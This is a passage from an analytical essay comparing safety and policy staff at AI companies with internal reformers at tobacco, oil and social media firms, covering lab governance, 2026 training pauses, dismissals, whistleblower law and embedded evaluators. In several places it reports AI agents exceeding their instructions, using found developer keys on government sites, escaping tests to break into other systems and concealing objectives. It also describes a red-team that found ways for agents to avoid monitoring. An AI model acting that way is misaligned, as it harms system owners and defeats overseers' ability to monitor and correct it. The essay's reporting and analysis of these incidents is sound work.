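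Former employees' knowledge of their old company goes out of date. Allen left Facebook in 2019, so he has no direct knowledge of the ranking system it uses today. Some knowledge stays useful much longer, such as the finding that short experiments undervalue quality. Old expertise can also become relevant again when others make decisions, as when Allen commented on the audit terms of Meta's settlement. Knowledge of particular safeguards probably goes out of date faster at AI companies, which release new models every few months. People at the Institute who still work for technology companies could provide newer information, but its confidentiality rules stop them from saying much about their own employers.

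Former employees also lose the chance to change a product directly. When Facebook stopped recommending political groups, the change affected its users at once, and no Integrity Institute publication is known to have had an effect on that scale. But the Civic Integrity team needed Mark Zuckerberg's approval for its most important proposals and often didn't get it. How much influence an employee would give up by leaving therefore depends on how often executives accept their proposals.

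The founders' experience is a poor guide to how most people fare after leaving. Brundage and Kokotajlo were well known before they resigned, and both found donors. Most of the integrity workers who lost their jobs after 2022 had neither advantage, and many came to the Institute looking for work.

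## How AI labs founded on a safety mission differ from tobacco and oil firms

Anthropic's seven founders had also worked at a technology company, OpenAI, and they started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to develop AI more safely. Unlike the founders of AVERI or the Integrity Institute, they set out to compete in their old industry instead of advising it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 hoping AI would speed up medicine, then came to see serious risks. He decided that how large those risks were depended on the choices of the people building AI. OpenAI's founders had a similar idea in 2015, when they set it up as a nonprofit so it wouldn't need to earn a return for investors.

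A mission-founded lab is an AI company whose founders gave the safe or beneficial development of AI as their reason for creating it. They named the danger from the start, wrote it into the company's legal documents and hired people who shared their concern. Philip Morris and Exxon had sold profitable products for decades before their scientists learned how much harm those products did. This difference is a serious objection to comparing the labs with those companies. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

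The difference also removes one of the main reasons tobacco lawyers refused a safer cigarette, which was that it would imply ordinary ones were dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei, its chief executive, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so a researcher there who finds a dangerous ability is confirming what he already says.

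### OpenAI's charter and foundation

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge the rival's values and chances of success, so the promise constrains it very little.

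In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and stayed under the nonprofit board's control. On 17 November 2023 the board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors protested, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

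An independent review found that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the episode is a poor test of whether the board could stop a dangerous product. But it does show that the staff of a lab founded on a safety mission threatened to quit en masse to get their chief executive reinstated. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale.

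OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. A special class of shares would preserve that control even if the foundation sold its stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

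An agreement with California's attorney general lets the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On paper, this is a much stronger veto than any of the tobacco scientists, sustainability officers or integrity teams had. A safety employee who failed to persuade Altman to hold back a model could still persuade the committee to halt its release.

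The committee's independence is less certain. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment of the restructuring. The exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that it was hard for directors with both roles "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". That temptation may grow if OpenAI goes public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but hadn't settled on a date.

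### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to give up profit but doesn't require it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have been free to accept or refuse. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance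 profit against the public benefit.

A second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust could at first choose one of five directors and was due to choose a majority later. It can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

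Outsiders have argued for years about how secure this power is. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust on terms Anthropic hadn't published. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the certificate as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the trust kept its special shares.

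The rules changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders own holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

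Founder control offers some protection from investors. A hedge fund such as Elliott, which pressed BP to return to oil, couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders. But Mark Zuckerberg's voting control at Facebook also made his refusals final. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board over a dangerous release. An Anthropic employee who wants to stop such a release therefore probably has to persuade the founders.

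### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic also tried to bind itself with a written rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't provide the safeguards a more powerful model would need.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that dropped the unconditional promise. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

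That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals. The main change was that its models had become powerful enough to make the promise expensive to keep. BP similarly weakened its plan to cut oil production after prices had risen. Anthropic faced pressure from competitors more than from shareholders, but employees who had joined because of the promise still lost it.

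### The pauses of 2026

Both companies later slowed down anyway.

| Announced, 2026 | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on its newest models, and its largest planned run for longer | To let safety, alignment and monitoring catch up |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites |
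| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next frontier model, from November to January | Better protection against theft, and better alignment |

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked the August pause to the break-in at Hugging Face. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that some commenters suspected OpenAI of using safety to explain away a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is true. But investors were already unhappy with OpenAI's revenue growth of 18 percent in a quarter, so the company had good reason to avoid looking slow.

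The second pause came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on federal websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public.

The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case for internal reformers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back because of concerns its own researchers had raised. But OpenAI announced the decision days after disclosing the government website incidents and the day before AI executives met President Trump, so there was also heavy outside pressure to delay.

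Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model until January, and Amodei said the delay was not a response to any specific incident. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Careful investors may already have known about the delay, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a delay disclosed in the prospectus that was probably the same one.

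Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model.

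In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Mowshowitz had predicted in October that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, and the delay shows that he was at least partly wrong. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, a kind of encouragement that BP's shareholders never gave its managers, although one day's trading proves little.

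The August pause did involve a written rule. According to Yicai, OpenAI thought Astra might reach its Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and this triggered stricter internal requirements. But OpenAI writes that framework itself, and executives at either company can decide to speed up again.

### When a mission justifies racing

Facebook, like the AI labs, had a mission, whereas nobody at the tobacco company Liggett thought that selling more of its cigarettes served humanity. When Facebook went public in 2012, Zuckerberg told investors that it "was not originally created to be a company" but to make the world more open and connected. In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote in an internal memo that connecting people was good in itself, even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated using the site. Bosworth later said he hadn't believed this and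 had wanted to provoke a debate, and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. But the memo shows how easily a mission can become a reason to accept harm.

A safety mission seems less open to this problem, but it can justify racing if staff believe their rivals are worse. Suppose a careless company has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds very powerful AI first, and a careful one has a 5 percent chance. If the careful company joins the race with a 40 percent chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 14 percent. But if the extra competition makes both companies rush and raises their risks by half, to 30 and 7.5 percent, the overall risk is 21 percent, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, and the real effect of competition is very hard to measure. The people estimating it also work for a company that wants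 to compete.

Amodei admits this tension. He wants a "Race to the Top", where other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, and says this works better if Anthropic leads, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His best evidence comes from hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. If he is right, people with scarce skills can influence several companies just by choosing between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety practices aren't good enough to make up for that.

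The prospectus partly supports him. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that using AI to build better AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A month later, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic presented this process to investors as its core business plan and warned that the company would lose to rivals without it.

Some major AI developers also weren't founded on a safety mission. Google and Meta were highly profitable advertising companies before they built large AI models. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is a partial exception because its founders worried about AI's dangers from the beginning. But they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google later rejected their request for more legal independence. Facebook's integrity teams remain a close precedent for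 safety staff at Google and Meta.

### Harms, benefits and openness

The worst harms from AI are still in the future, if they come at all. Tobacco reformers could point to tumours in mice and to dead smokers, and smokers' families and state governments eventually sued. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, so AI staff can't rely on the kind of litigation that did most to change the tobacco and social media companies. Exxon in 1980 is a better comparison, because its scientists were also warning about damage that hadn't happened yet. AI staff do already have some evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

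AI's possible benefits are also very large. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Philip Morris's task force struggled to say why the company should exist, but few people at Anthropic would struggle to say why theirs should. This distinguishes AI from tobacco but not from oil, which heated homes and moved food. Large benefits also give executives a good argument against delay, because they can say that more people will die the longer they wait.

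AI labs' openness about risk distinguishes them from tobacco firms in the 1960s, but not from every company since. Philip Morris accepted in 2000 that smoking causes disease and kept selling cigarettes. Openness may also weaken any future complaint to the SEC like Frances Haugen's, because what a company tells investors is closer to what it knows if it has warned them about human extinction. Such a complaint could still succeed if the company made a false claim about a particular safeguard.

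The most useful difference for reformers is that AI developers can change their product. A cigarette company can't make cigarettes that don't burn, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back new models while it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It also limited its own employees' use of one model during further testing. Some safety problems will be harder to fix through engineering. Customers want models that persist at tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the company may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

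### Published arguments over the comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known academic case for the tobacco comparison. It compares how tobacco and technology companies funded universities in order to look responsible, influence what scientists studied and find friendly academics. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding the Abdallas could trace had received money from large technology companies.

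The paper's argument concerns influence over research, so it holds whether or not AI is as harmful as smoking. A founding safety mission doesn't refute the argument, since a sincere company can also make its critics dependent on it. But taking a grant doesn't prove that a researcher changed a conclusion, and technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, employ many of the field's best scientists and have ordinary reasons to fund research.

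Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian in 2024 that the evidence on smoking was available by 1955, but serious regulation took decades because the industry distracted people. He said AI companies were doing the same. The comparison fits AI companies' lobbying better than their public statements, since Altman and Amodei have both called for a slowdown.

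In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies. He treats openness as the way to avoid this, but critics of the cigarette and opioid companies also blamed them for continuing to sell their products.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that there was yet a known danger to conceal. He said in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. That was fair for the models of 2023, but it is much less convincing after the incidents of 2026.

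In June 2026 Amodei compared AI instead to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing of frontier models. These products are a better match than tobacco or oil for a useful technology that engineers can improve. But aviation has had internal reformers too. Boeing employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the FAA had left much of the safety certification to Boeing.

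## Policy and safety staff at AI companies, 2023–2026

Before most AI companies had safety frameworks, large technology firms employed AI ethics workers to check products for problems such as racial bias. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

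The interviewees rarely met open hostility. Product teams said they wanted to help, then ran out of time before a launch. Product managers controlled the schedules, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

Company targets were another obstacle. An intern at a firm that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful content alone would lose the firm more money than slowing its spread, but he never saw any. He also had three bosses in three months because the firm kept reorganising its teams. With each reorganisation, ethics workers lost the contacts they relied on.

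Ethics workers had no power to require changes, so they used persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product, much as Meyerson's tempered radicals might have. Another quit because he expected that he would one day find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection.

Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these problems were, and frustrated people may have been more willing to talk. But the researchers also contacted ten product managers at big technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an ethics team at their company. A few interviewees worked at firms that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and had a committee to review sensitive projects. They mostly approved of this process.

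The closest recent equivalent for AI companies is a set of cases published in 2026 by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. It covers six named people and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels first, and in every case the company later changed something. That success rate is misleading, because AIWI picked its 22 cases from more than 70, and a disclosure that changes nothing is less likely to become well known. Some changes were small. Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator after an employee complained about violent and sexualised pictures, but kept it on the market.

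OpenAI's safety staff have had the same trouble with reorganisations. The company dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, both left in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In the 2023 interviews, ethics workers said they did best when they joined a project early, which gives some support to OpenAI's argument for moving safety work into its research division. But a merged team may have no senior leader whose main job is to object.

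### Frameworks and safety reports

Policy staff at frontier AI companies have an advantage over the earlier ethics workers because they write the safety frameworks for deciding whether a model is ready. These frameworks include the cyberattack threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra.

A California law, SB 53, has made such documents harder to ignore since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They still decide what the framework promises, but if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a policy employee can now warn a manager that skipping a promised test would be illegal.

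Safety reports constrain a company less, because their writers can disclose that a test was short but can't make it longer. According to AIWI's summary, insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released.

Policy staff have also opposed products. In the best-known example, Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy at OpenAI, opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 and said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). The timing suggests that her opposition may have contributed to the firing, but outsiders cannot check either account.

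### Public statements and lobbying

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked legislators to restrict state lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred, and they largely agreed. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly asked Newsom to sign it, some of them contradicting their own employer. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

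The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the duty to publish safety plans but left out most of the liability.

| Company | Earlier public position | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Advanced AI could be catastrophic and needs rules | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Government should license the most powerful models | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules |
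| Google | AI needs regulation | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Heavy rules would damage openly available models | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and set up a California political fund while it was pending |

OpenAI's lobbying differed most from its public statements. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to lighten the AI Act's rules for general-purpose systems. In 2025 the company asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. Congress hadn't passed a federal law, so blocking the state laws would have left very few rules, though a company can sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. Meta's lobbying was more consistent with its public statements, mainly because it had never asked for strict regulation.

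Anthropic had the better record in California, but its draft federal bill was weaker than its public statements. In June 2026 the company called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic's published policy is to oppose this unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

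Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The explanation may be true, since early drafts often contain mistakes. But Anthropic promised the change after a leak and outside criticism, even though it employs many people who care about this issue.

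AI companies and their executives also fund election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation and started with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Lobbying can also affect research inside a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's policy team, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. This is one critic's account, but it resembles Tom Cunningham's complaint that Facebook's policy team blocked changes that might anger politicians.

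### Letters, resignations and dismissals in 2026

About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune. The 2026 disputes involved more companies and many people who stayed.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from internal tests and broken into other companies' systems. Later that month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories asked for government action, which no single chief executive could veto, and they were too numerous to punish easily.

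There is little sign that the letter alone slowed anyone down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer, but they attributed the pauses to the break-ins. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The post had more than 115 million views within days.

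Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had shares in OpenAI. His case gives only limited support to critics' frequent suspicion that people who resign from AI companies have already made their fortunes. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried that it would have to. His resignation is therefore better evidence about the pressure on Anthropic than about any particular failure there.

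Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

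No tobacco company scientist could have said anything similar in public and kept his job. But Hubinger and Marks weren't contradicting their chief executive, Amodei, who has given higher estimates of the danger himself. A harder test would be whether an employee could publicly oppose the release of a particular model and keep their job.

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

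The researchers replied a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Korbak said he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was part of his work. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

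OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but still didn't identify the information. It had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says the company suspected them of leaking model designs. OpenAI had reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But disappearing messages don't show what anyone shared, and the researchers deny passing on confidential information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but argued that OpenAI still had to say what kind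 of information could justify such a damaging step.

David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the first report of the dismissals. No connection between the two is known. Robinson had drafted OpenAI's rules, but he argued in an essay for The Atlantic that better rules and new laws would not be enough. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

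He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (The News International). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safeguards, but this didn't really address his criticism, since he was objecting to the method of continually making improvements after each problem.

The strongest evidence about OpenAI's response to its own staff came out at the end of October, when twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*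 (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, applied to a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead.

The replay overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had studied the incident before it ran them. The sequence of events is still unusually clear. Employees identified the problem, executives refused, citing speed, and the company adopted closer monitoring only after an outside victim was harmed. The ethics workers of 2023 had described the same conflict with launch dates.

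### What the law protects

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half the signatories were anonymous. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism was fair, although they were protesting against the agreements that kept them from giving details.

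Kokotajlo had refused to sign one of those agreements, risking about $2 million in shares, or 85 percent of his family's wealth. AIWI says his case influenced SB 53, the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers, but concedes that the direct link is unknown.

| Protection | Who can use it | Whom they can tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn" letter | Current and former employees | The public, after other routes fail | A request to companies |
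| SB 53, California | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues able to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Employees and contractors | Managers, regulators and Congress | Proposed in 2025 |

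SB 53 applies when an employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

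SB 53 covers employees responsible for managing safety risks, so it would probably protect a researcher who tests models but might not protect a lobbyist who learns that the company is misleading legislators. Its list of who can receive protected reports also leaves out journalists and outside safety groups. Korbak and his colleagues may well have counted as covered employees, but the act would not normally have protected a conversation with Greenblatt.

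European law is broader and, under certain conditions, protects people who go public after they have reported a breach and received no adequate response. But many frontier AI employees work in California, where a European directive offers little protection against dismissal.

The proposed federal act would cover employees throughout the United States, including contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. AIWI still described it as a proposal in early 2026. In late October, Casar and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, a promise that would have been much less necessary if Congress had already made such firings illegal.

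### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, staff from these organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

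These evaluators have permission to publish what they find, which employees lacked. An employee who thinks a safety report is misleading can complain to a manager or resign, whereas METR can say so publicly, and its staff don't depend on the company for promotion. Embedded evaluators may also give employees an approved outsider to talk to, which could prevent disputes like Korbak's if the company makes clear what staff may tell the evaluators.

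METR's earlier work at OpenAI suggests how much this might achieve. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

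Two OpenAI employees had privately raised a similar concern months earlier without success. METR's report was not the only reason for the change, because the Hugging Face break-in had made the problem impossible to deny. But the report gave outsiders a detailed account of the weaknesses, which the employees' warnings could not.

Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a launch. METR has only its reputation and its right to publish, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could presumably end or narrow that evaluator's access later. Doing so would attract attention, which gives the evaluators some protection.

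The White House accord adds some government pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that all six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety staff and outside evaluators, these commitments change little until the standards exist. The commitments could matter more at SpaceX, whose AI business, xAI, had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025, according to AIWI. No employee there could have created a safety department alone. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could set up the department without intending to follow its advice. The standards due in January would be a better safeguard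 if they required companies to let the new teams delay a launch.

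## The arguments for joining, staying and leaving

The safety teams promised under the White House accord may soon offer jobs to more people who worry about AI. Those people will get conflicting advice about whether to accept, much of it from people who have faced the same choice. These advisers have useful knowledge, but also a reason to think they chose well.

### Joining or staying

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at frontier AI companies mainly for the work itself. A safety researcher there can use stronger models and more computing power than one outside, and someone writing safety policies can talk to the people who will have to follow them. 80,000 Hours also favours jobs in information security and some in governance, but it advises against most others, such as sales and fundraising, unless the applicant is very confident that the company is a force for good.

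The guide gives much less weight to influence. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there, though it can be a bonus. Its newer page for AI company staff gives influence more weight and warns them that their influence "may disappear soon".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for avoiding it.

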